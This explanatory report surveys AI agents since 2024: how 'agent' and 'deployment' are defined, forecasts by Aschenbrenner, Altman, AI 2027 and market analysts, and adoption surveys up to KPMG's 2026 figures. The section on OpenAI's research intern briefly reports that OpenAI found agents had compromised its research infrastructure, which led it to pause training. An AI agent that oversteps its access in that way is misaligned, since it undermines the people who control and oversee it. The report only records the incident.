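# Autonomous AI agents since 2024: what was forecast and what has been deployed

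## What counts as an autonomous agent, and as deployment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through software tools, such as a web browser, a calendar, a customer database or a computer's command line. The actions range from looking up a fact to sending a payment. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which by itself only produces text. Since 2024, AI companies, market analysts and forecasters have predicted that agents would soon do a large share of work on their own.

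Whether autonomous agents have been deployed as forecast depends partly on definitions, because neither "agent" nor "deployed" has a fixed meaning. It also depends on whether the forecast is about how widely people use agents or how much they let agents do alone. One company may give every employee an agent but require them to approve each action, while another runs a single agent all night unsupervised.

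### The agent loop

Suppose a person types, "Move my Thursday dental appointment to a morning next week when I'm free." The model receives this goal and a list of the tools it may use, here an email search, a calendar and a browser. It responds by requesting a search of the person's email for the clinic's confirmation. The model cannot run the search itself, so a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, runs it. The harness then adds the result, which includes the clinic's name and a booking number, to the text that the model works from.

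The model next requests the calendar, which shows free mornings on Tuesday and Friday. It opens the clinic's booking page and finds one morning slot, on Friday at 9:30. It tries to move the appointment but gets an error because the site requires a date of birth. A second email search finds the date on an old registration form, and the next attempt succeeds. The model then updates the calendar, writes a short message saying the appointment has moved, and requests nothing further, so the harness stops. The errand took seven tool calls, each a single action the agent took through software. It took one turn, which is the work an agent does between a person's instruction and its next stop.

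In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He explains that the goal matters because it gives the loop a stopping condition. The growing record of earlier steps also serves as a short-term memory. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, emphasizes the results returned at each step, which let the agent check its progress against something outside the model. In the dental example, a plan written in advance would have failed at the date of birth. The agent could recover because it used the error message to choose its next step. The same structure lets mistakes accumulate. If the first search had returned the wrong clinic, every later step would have built on that error. Developers therefore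 often cap the number of steps, and an agent may also stop early to ask for help or for a decision.

### Chatbots, workflows and agents

A chatbot would answer the same request with text, such as instructions for rescheduling or a draft email to the clinic, and the person would do the rest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agent products, points out that an agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's mistakes often do damage only once a person acts on them.

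A fixed automated workflow takes actions, but it follows steps that a programmer set in advance. The clinic might have one in which a language model sorts each incoming email into "reschedule", "cancel" or "billing". For "reschedule", the program looks up the next free slot and sends a standard offer. This system uses a language model and changes real bookings, but it won't look for a missing date of birth unless somebody has written that step. Anthropic's guide distinguishes workflows, in which code determines the order of steps, from agents, in which the model does. The guide recommends the simplest arrangement that works, which for a predictable job is often a workflow or even a single call to a model.

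Commercial products can be hard to classify. Many of the business platforms that Staufer and colleagues examined are workflow builders, in which a customer lays out a fixed sequence of steps and an agent operates inside some of them. To be included, a system had to manage at least three tool calls on its own, choose among tools, and have "write access", the ability to change things as well as read them. It also had to handle a range of tasks, which excluded the programming assistant GitHub Copilot as too narrow. Of 95 candidates, 30 met all the criteria, which also covered reach and public availability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of usage records, used a much broader definition that included any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A coding assistant can therefore count as an agent under one definition but not the other.

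Willison once gathered 211 definitions of "agent" from readers on Twitter and used a language model to help sort them into 13 groups. By September 2025 he judged that engineers, at least, had settled on defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still found no standard definition. It contrasts OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses the model's control over its own process. OpenAI's describes a result that a customer might want, while Anthropic's describes a mechanism that an engineer could check. Willison may well be right about engineers, but most surveys of adoption go to managers. He warns that business people often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff, and a survey of large companies about their "agent strategy" may be measuring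 that idea.

### Agent washing

Loose definitions also help sellers market existing products as agents. In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) called this "agent washing" when the products have no substantial ability to act as agents. Its examples were AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats set sequences of clicks and keystrokes under fixed rules. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors offering agents were genuine. In its announcement, it did not name those vendors or explain how it identified them, so the figure is best read as a rough judgement that relabelling was common.

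The practice of rebranding chatbots as agents persists. In November 2026, the trade press was still offering marketers a way to tell real agents from rebranded chatbots (Rijo, 2026, *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*).

Product labels can distort adoption figures. A clinic that has sent automatic reminders since 2021 might renew its contract, find that the product is now called an "agent", and truthfully answer "yes" on a questionnaire about using agents. Conversely, a firm whose programmers use a capable coding agent may know it only as an assistant and answer "no". Some researchers accept whatever label the respondent uses. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners how many systems they worked on that they would personally describe as agents, "agentic" or assistants. That is reasonable in a study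 of how engineers build such systems, but it would be a weak basis for estimating how many exist.

### Stages of deployment

"Deployed" can describe anything from an agent that a vendor has only advertised to one that does routine work. The table shows this range using the example of a clinic that acquires its own rescheduling agent.

| Stage | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The organisation could use an agent, but need not have done so | The booking software includes an agent; nobody has switched it on |
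| Piloted | A limited group tries the agent before general use | Two receptionists test it at one branch for a month |
| In production | The agent does regular work for real users or customers | Every branch uses it for patients' bookings |
| In production with human approval | A person approves the agent's actions before they take effect | A receptionist confirms each change of appointment |
| Unattended | Actions with real effects go through without prior approval | The agent moves bookings overnight |

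The last two rows divide agents in production (the third row) by whether they work with approval or unattended. Some do both, depending on the task. A report that gives only the third row doesn't establish whether the agent works autonomously.

Researchers define deployment differently. The questionnaire from Pan and colleagues distinguished between active production, pilots, systems under development, prototypes, retired systems and research projects. Their main analysis combined production and pilots as "deployed agents", which left 86 of 306 responses. They had reason to do this, since many of the systems served large numbers of real users. But readers who take "deployed" to mean "in production" will overestimate how far along those systems were in development.

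An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it decides and acts without a person approving or directing each step. Whoever sets up the system largely chooses how much autonomy it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It holds the model and its tools constant across all five to show that the same system can operate at any level. An approver signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent cannot proceed, while an observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

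In some software, a single setting determines how much an agent involves people. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines AutoGen, an open-source agent framework that connects a model to tools, memory and a control loop. An AutoGen agent set to "always" seeks human input after every step, one set to "terminate" seeks it only about when to end, and one set to "never" does not wait for anyone. Each agent has its own setting, so one may converse with the user while several others run on "never". A search of the code would then find a human in the loop, even though most of the work would go ahead without that person.

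Defaults matter for the same reason. HubSpot's Breeze, a business product in the index by Staufer and colleagues, requires approval by default, but agents triggered by data changes can run in the background without it. Some browser agents ask permission only for risky steps such as logging in or paying. Vendors also disagree on whether approval belongs in the definition of an agent. Rijo notes that the marketing software company Klaviyo includes human sign-off in its description, while Amazon's guide leaves it out.

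"Human in the loop" is also a broad term, covering anyone who approves, reviews or can redirect an agent's work. A receptionist who watches bookings change on a screen and can halt the agent is in the loop, but the agent is unattended by the table's definition because each change takes effect before she can object.

### Units of measurement

Surveys usually count organisations, because a researcher can ask one manager to answer for a whole company. A bank where three people use an agent therefore counts the same as one where 30,000 do. The manager may also not know about agents that staff have installed for themselves.

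Counting users corrects for size but gives a person who tried an agent once this month the same weight as one who relies on it all day. For products that combine a chatbot and an agent, the total also includes many people who only chat. Some agents have no user in the ordinary sense. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved while the task runs.

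There is no agreed measure of how much work counts as one task, although tasks seem closer to what matters. *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*, from Salesforce, a large seller of business software, defines the unit as one discrete task that an agent has accomplished, but counts a processed prompt, a completed chain of reasoning or a single tool call as a unit. The dental errand, which is one task to the patient, could yield seven units or more from its tool calls alone. Salesforce's running total of 3.8 billion units therefore measures activity on its platform and cannot be converted into a number of jobs done.

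Salesforce designed the unit to replace token counts, which it regards as a vanity metric. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the criticism is fair because an agent that flounders uses more of them than one that succeeds quickly. But according to Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026), the new metric's output is unique to each customer. Singapore Airlines uses it to track how long agents take to resolve service issues, while the retailer Williams Sonoma uses it to judge how agents reason through product recommendations, so the two companies' results can't be compared.

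A model provider can count tool calls directly. Anthropic did so in its 2026 study of autonomy and described the method's limits. It had no reliable way to group separate calls from outside customers' systems into jobs. Work that needs many small steps, such as repeatedly editing code files, counts for more than work that needs few, so a field's share of tool calls is not its share of agents or users. The records also mix real work with tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its data took place. It also could not see whether a person reviewed the output later.

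Running time shows whether agents work for long stretches, but a faster model would appear less autonomous because it finishes the same job sooner. Splitting a job among several agents working at once has the same effect. Running time is also easy to confuse with time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, an agent might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person five hours.

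A description of one product can mix several units. In a later report on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and put average use at 20 hours a week. Fewer than two sessions per person in half a year are too few to account for 20 hours a week, so the sessions are evidently a sample. Their number reflects the size of the study more than the popularity of the tool.

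### One thousand invented firms

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 600 have tried an agent, 200 of those have one in production, and 40 of those let it act unattended on some task. The reported adoption rate could be 60%, 20% or 4%, depending on which stage is counted.

Estimates of how many firms have adopted AI agents depend on which stage of adoption is counted. For the same firms on the same day, a software vendor could accurately report 60% adoption, an economist who counts only regular use could report 20%, and a safety researcher who counts only firms that let agents act without approval could report 4%.

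The percentage also depends on which group is in the denominator. The 40 firms with unattended agents are 4% of all firms but 20% of the firms with an agent in production. "20%" can therefore mean the share of all firms that use agents regularly, or the share of those regular users that let agents act alone. If another 150 of the 600 firms are running pilots, a study that counts pilots as deployment will report 35%. If 100 of the 600 tried only a relabelled chatbot, the vendor's 60% should have been 50%.

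Trends are just as sensitive to the definition. Suppose that a year later 660 firms have tried an agent and 80 let one act unattended. Adoption has grown by 10% on the vendor's measure and doubled on the safety researcher's. Neither figure measures how much work the agents do, since a firm among the 80 may let its agent only move dental appointments overnight.

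## What was forecast between 2024 and 2026

Some forecasters predicted what agents would be able to do, and others predicted how much people and organisations would use them. A single laboratory can demonstrate a predicted capability, but widespread adoption requires many organisations to buy agents, connect them to their own systems and keep using them. The best-known statements often didn't distinguish capability from adoption, and several came from people who sell agents or invest in AI.

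### Drop-in remote workers by 2027

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential early forecast, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He had by then started an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expected chatbots to develop into "something that looks more like drop-in remote worker replacements", agents that a company could take on like new employees. Such an agent would read its messages, use the company's software and work on its own for weeks to finish a project.

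Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027, in a passage that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted. He based the forecast on counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. His chapter explaining the method, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), likened GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He estimated that the computing power used in training had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms had contributed about as much again. He reasoned that four more years of both would bring another jump of similar size, and that removing practical handicaps, such as a chatbot's inability to use a computer, would then let a clever model do a worker's job.

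This is mainly a forecast of capability. To confirm it, an agent would have to take over weeks of ordinary remote work by the end of 2027 in companies that had not rebuilt their routines around it. Slow adoption before then would not refute it, because Aschenbrenner thought companies might still be struggling to fit weaker agents into their work when the drop-in worker arrived. He thought economic use could then rise abruptly.

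*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of his major predictions against evidence from mid-2026. It rated three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also specified what evidence would change each verdict, which few graders of AI forecasts have done.

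### Agents that "join the workforce" in 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might that year "'join the workforce' and materially change the output of companies". OpenAI sells agents, and later that month it launched one that operates a web browser. Altman qualified his forecast with "we believe" and "may". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) quoted him correctly but told readers that agents "will" join the workforce.

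Because the statement says "may", nothing that happened in 2025 could have refuted it. Without that word, whether it came true depends on how one reads the rest. If "the first AI agents" means a few agents doing regular work at a few companies, programmers' use of coding agents was enough. "Materially change the output of companies" is a stricter condition. Showing that it was met would require evidence that firms produced measurably more, or different things, and some way to rule out causes other than agents.

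Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a more concrete forecast. He said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year after Altman's post, the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted both men in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* and treated the forecast as a failure. That judgment is fair to Weil's forecast, since few people regularly used agents for everyday errands that year. It is less fair to Altman's, because programmers' tools alone could satisfy its wording.

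By June 2025, Altman was writing as if the first part of his forecast had already come true. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the year "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". He expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights, and thought 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. All three claims are about capability, and none repeats the earlier claim about agents that "materially change the output of companies". One original result from a model would satisfy the claim for 2026, even if no company had put an agent to work. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the passage bold but noted how much depended on the word "may" and on what the other terms meant. He suggested that tasks in the real world could include both folding one towel and running a kitchen.

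Anthropic, which sells agents, forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, restated the forecast in testable terms in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and put its chance of coming true at around 6%. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had been more precise and had added predictions that outsiders could check before the deadline.

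### OpenAI's research intern

During a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026. More advanced AI research would follow by March 2028, The Information reported. Altman called the later system a "legitimate AI researcher" (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). These were goals OpenAI set for its own laboratory, so it could reach them whether or not anyone else used agents.

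On September 6, 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In support it published data on how its research staff used coding agents:

- By mid-August the median member of the research organisation, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. At the 90th percentile the figure was more than $7,000.
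- Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June their total running time had been below that of the staff.
- Between January and July agents succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, across several levels of difficulty.
- Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

For an eight-hour workday, the second figure means that agents ran for about 25 hours while one person worked for eight, usually because several ran at once. The figure doesn't measure how much of that time was well spent. An hour an agent spent pursuing a dead end counts as much as an hour spent finding the fault in a training run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) similarly says that the ratio indicates how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

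The data on success and intervention relate more directly to the goal. They fit OpenAI's definition, which requires human direction, but they also show that the definition is modest. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided when to scale up or stop, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The success rates also come from an automated classifier and exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements. Someone who expected an intern to work alone on a problem for days might reasonably have judged the goal unmet.

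The announcement also said that in July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, a setback none of the forecasts had mentioned. The company shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported the pause alongside the claim about the intern. OpenAI still aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which it says would work "under human supervision".

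### AI 2027

The most detailed public forecast was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month from mid-2025. The scenario describes agents both in the laboratory and in use, so it contains forecasts of capability and adoption. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland had a strong record in forecasting competitions. They now work at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that does not sell agents.

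*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a budget, but that these would "struggle to get widespread usage". Meanwhile, coding and research agents would begin to change those professions out of public view. The agents would be unreliable, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies would still find uses for them.

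In the section for late 2026, "AI Takes Some Jobs", the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. Hiring and wage records could confirm or refute this. In March 2027 OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In July 2027 it sells the public a "cheap remote worker" that is better than its typical employee, and companies almost stop hiring programmers. Confirming this would require such a product on sale and evidence that employers responded within weeks.

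According to a note added to AI 2027 in November 2025, 2027 had been the forecasters' modal year, the single most likely one, though people often quote the scenario as a prediction that all of this will happen then. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The forecasters also wrote that progress during 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than in the story, and that their picture of the period up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than what followed. If the cheap remote worker does not appear in July 2027, that would therefore count against the story, but only mildly against the forecasters' beliefs.

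### How its authors graded it

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each measurable prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means the real world kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. As a rough illustration, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which gives a pace of a third.

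Across all categories, progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure, though it was less favorable to them, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

Their results varied considerably by subject. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was behind the forecast, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of how big it was at the start. For coding ability, the research group METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete at a given success rate, called their time horizon. At an 80% success rate, the horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of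 the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of their originally published curve, which contained an error.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in software, the size of a forecast's error depends heavily on which scores the grader uses. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025, and its authors later recorded a best actual score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), gave the same model 80% and a later one 82% in September, and called the forecast remarkably close. The higher scores match those that Anthropic reported when it let a model make several attempts and pick the best. Even these scores fell short of the forecast, which was made only a few months ahead.

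The authors gave short written verdicts instead of scores on the passages about agents in use. They judged the scenario correct in predicting that consumer agents would struggle to gain wide use, and broadly accurate in predicting that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. They thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. As evidence that coding agents had begun to change programming, they cited Anthropic's Claude Code, which by September 2025 was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. They conceded that, contrary to the scenario, people had not made much use of agents through workplace chat programs such as Slack.

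These verdicts are the most relevant to deployment, but they are also the least precise part of the grading. The prediction that "Many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows" would be true whether a hundred companies did so or a hundred thousand. The 65% figure, which most people remember, rests mainly on benchmarks, computing power, money and estimates of research speed, so it does not mean that companies adopted 65% as many agents as forecast.

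In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70% to 90%. Part of the increase could come from changes to the scoring. The project had dropped older predictions, including forecasts of mid-2025 benchmark scores that had proved too high, and had begun to estimate the research speed-up separately for public and internal models. It judged the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", to be very accurate, but called mid-2026 "more of a miss" because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. Its largest numerical error was in forecasting public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey it had chosen to track.

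They also revised their forecasts, pushing their dates back during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Since August they have stated that these dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. A late arrival caused by regulation would therefore not count as an error.

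A wider group of forecasters, surveyed by AI Digest, overestimated progress on a measure of AI ability but underestimated revenue. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI and the survey's organisers report that respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Much of that revenue came from chatbots, so it does not measure the adoption of agents.

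### What the analysts forecast

Market analysts gave their forecasts as percentages with deadlines, which makes them look easier to check. The table lists the ones that the press and vendors have repeated most often. Gartner sells research and advice to both buyers and sellers of technology. Deloitte is a consultancy that helps clients install agents, and IDC is a market research firm.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What would settle it |
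|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, November 2024 | Of companies that use generative AI, 25% launch agent pilots or proofs of concept in 2025, and 50% in 2027 | A survey of such companies that counts trials separately from regular use |
| IDC, May 2025 | 1.3 billion AI agents exist by 2028 | A count based on an agreed definition of one agent |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024 | Records of a representative sample of decisions, showing who or what made each |
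| Gartner, June 2025 | Organisations cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | A list of projects, followed from start to finish |
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% of business applications include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025 | An inventory of the applications on sale |

Deloitte's forecast is the easiest to meet because it counts trials. A company that gave one team an agent for a month would count, even if it never used the agent again. The percentages cover only companies that already used generative AI. Articles that repeat the forecast often say that companies will "deploy" agents, which suggests regular use rather than trials.

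Gartner's forecast for business applications is about what software makers put into their products. In the clinic example, it would come true once the booking software included an agent, even if the receptionist never switched it on. It is the only forecast in the table with a 2026 deadline. Gartner published it in August, two months after forecasting that 33% of business applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028, a lower figure with a deadline two years later. The two forecasts may differ because Gartner meant something different by "task-specific agents", or because it changed its mind as vendors rushed to add the feature.

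The forecast of 15% of work decisions is the only one of the five that directly concerns autonomy. It would also be the hardest to check, because an office worker makes hundreds of small decisions a day and nobody records them. Banks' software was already blocking suspicious card payments without human approval long before 2024, so the starting figure of zero makes sense only if Gartner excludes older automated systems. A researcher would also have to decide whether an agent that sorts 200 emails has made 200 decisions or one, and that choice could put the same office well below 15% or far above it.

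Gartner forecast that 40% of agent projects would be cancelled because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Cancellations are compatible with rapid growth, though headlines have often presented the forecast as a sign that agents are failing. If companies start 1,000 projects and cancel 400, they still have 600 new ones. Gartner also forecast at the same time that agents would spread through business software. Judging whether 40% is high would require knowing the cancellation rate for ordinary software projects, many of which companies also abandon.

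IDC's forecast of 1.3 billion agents comes from a study sponsored by Microsoft, which sells tools for building agents. There is no natural way to count agents. An employee who sets up one agent to summarise meetings and another to file expenses has created two, whether they run daily or never again, while an agent that serves a million customers may count as one. The total could therefore pass 1.3 billion even if agents take over very little work.

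### The cautious forecasts

At the start of 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, published 25 predictions for the year. He expected that companies would hype agents endlessly but that agents would remain far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%.

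Marcus and *AI 2027* made similar forecasts about agents for 2025, although they disagree sharply about where AI is heading. Both predicted that agents would be heavily advertised but unreliable. Marcus made an exception for narrow uses, while *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would start to transform programming. The growth of Claude Code in 2025 fits *AI 2027* better, because programming is a large field. The prediction that AI would replace less than a tenth of all workers was safer, since hardly any forecaster expected it to replace that many within a year.

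In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, predicted a "decade of agents" rather than a "year of agents". He thought agents were not yet good enough to hire as employees or interns, partly because they could not reliably operate a computer or keep learning from what people told them. When asked about the bottlenecks, he replied, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had contributed to the timeline research for *AI 2027*, used the exchange to support its own slower forecast. It had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters expected.

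Karpathy's forecast is mostly about capability, and it would be wrong if agents could do an ordinary employee's job well before 2035. He has since revised his view of coding. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically have worked since. Part of the progress that he said in October 2025 would take years had happened in two months, though this does not settle the question for other jobs.

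In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published less than two weeks after *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued instead that AI would transform the economy over decades. They expect it to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish three stages that move at different speeds: inventing an AI method, developing products that use it, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to alter its procedures, train its staff and settle who is responsible for errors. They compare this with electricity, which raised factory output substantially only after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines, some decades after the first generating stations.

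They also warned against measuring adoption by the number of users. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, which suggested that it was spreading faster than the personal computer had. But most users used it only occasionally, and the same study estimated its share of working hours at between 0.5% and 3.5%, which is consistent with the slower adoption they forecast.

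Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is harder to score than Gartner's because they named no year or percentage. A more capable model would not refute it, since they expect use to trail ability however quickly ability grows. The strongest evidence against it would be rapid adoption where they expect delay, for example if, within a few years of the first capable agents, most hospitals let them change prescriptions without a doctor's approval or most banks let them grant mortgages alone.

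## How many organisations run agents

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 found that between about 10% and almost 90% of organisations had AI agents. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different stages of deployment and some surveyed only large companies. Nearly all of the researchers work for businesses that sell agents or advice about them.

Two Gartner surveys from May and June 2025 produced figures of 17% and 75% for agent use. One covered 2,501 chief information officers and other technology executives, at organisations of every size and in every region. According to the website Enterprise DNA, 17% of these organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. The other survey (Gartner, 2025) covered 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees. Of these, 75% said they were piloting, were deploying or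 had already deployed some form of agent.

The two results are compatible, because an organisation testing an agent with one team counts towards the 75% but not the 17%, and because the second survey excluded small employers. Only 15% of the software managers were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight. The 17% figure is for mid-2025, although Enterprise DNA presented it in 2026 as the position "to date".

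### Counting agents in regular use

Researchers who asked about agents in production reported the lowest figures. In *Tech Trends 2026*, Deloitte reported that 11% of the organisations in its 2025 survey of American technology leaders had agents in production. Another 14% had agents ready to deploy, and 38% were running pilots. Counting all three groups as adopters would give 63%. Databricks, which sells a platform for storing data and building agents, put the share of organisations that had deployed agents at 19%, close to Gartner's figure.

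In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (2025), 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents somewhere, and another 39% had begun to experiment, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. McKinsey describes "scaling" as expanding the use of a technology within at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. People often quote the survey's finding that no more than 10% of respondents were scaling agents in any given function, but this is a much narrower measure than adoption anywhere in a company. If one firm scales agents in IT and another in marketing, two firms have adopted agents, but each function has only one adopter.

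McKinsey asked about each function only if the respondent's organisation already used AI there regularly. It then recalculated the answers as a share of the full sample, so the 10% applies to all respondents. However, scaling is slightly different from production. For example, a chain of clinics that has run one rescheduling agent at every branch for a year and plans no others might reasonably answer that it is not scaling agents.

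Google Cloud's 2025 survey of senior leaders found that 52% had agents in production, but it counted only executives at organisations that already used generative AI. Agents are bound to be rare at the organisations it left out, so the share of all organisations would be lower. If 70 of every 100 companies used generative AI, for instance, and 52% of those ran agents, the share of all companies would be about 36%. Google Cloud sells the models and computing services on which companies build agents.

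### Counting any agent at all

Microsoft reports, based on usage records, that 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use agents. It counted a company if an agent built with Microsoft's simple agent-building tools was active there during four weeks in November 2025. Unlike questionnaire answers, these records don't depend on a manager's memory or interpretation. But a company with 100,000 staff counts even if its only agent is one employee's tool for summarising meetings. The figure is good evidence that few very large companies keep agents out altogether, but it doesn't show how many rely on them for important work.

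An even higher share of firms, 88%, said they had built agentic AI into their systems in a KPMG survey of technology executives, which the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times* (证券时报) reported on in June 2026. KPMG is an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. The 88% could include firms whose only agent came with a software subscription.

The figures from KPMG's surveys vary almost as much as those from the whole field. In March 2026 KPMG published the first wave of its Global AI Pulse, a survey of 2,110 business leaders in 20 countries. *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (KPMG, 2026) reports that 32% of companies were deploying and scaling agents and a further 27% were orchestrating several agents across the business, a total of 59%. Enterprise DNA's account of the same survey led with 11%, the share of companies whose agents were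 producing results across the whole enterprise.

### KPMG's quarterly survey

Every quarter, KPMG also surveys executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the frequent surveys on agents, this one has run the longest, and journalists often use it to show a trend. The table gives the shares that KPMG reported as having deployed agents and as running pilots.

| Wave | Deployed | Piloting | What KPMG counted as deployed |
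|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 11% | – | At least some agents deployed |
| Q1 2025 | 11% | 65% | Same |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | 57% | Same |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | 55% | Same |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | 62% | Agents deployed |
| Q1 2026 | 54% | 30% | Scaling or deploying agents, orchestrating several, or developing multi-agent systems |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | 35% | Scaling agents across functions, orchestrating several, or developing multi-agent systems |
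| Q3 2026 | 62% | – | Variously "deployment" and "building, testing, or deploying" |

The figures up to the third quarter of 2025 come from KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), except the one for late 2024. That figure is inferred from a report by HRO Today that deployment had stood at 11% for two quarters before it tripled. In October 2025, Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that deployment at major American organisations had entered "a period of hyper-growth" (*From ‘fear factor’ to ‘cognitive fatigue’*, 2025), but it fell by 16 percentage points in the next survey wave.

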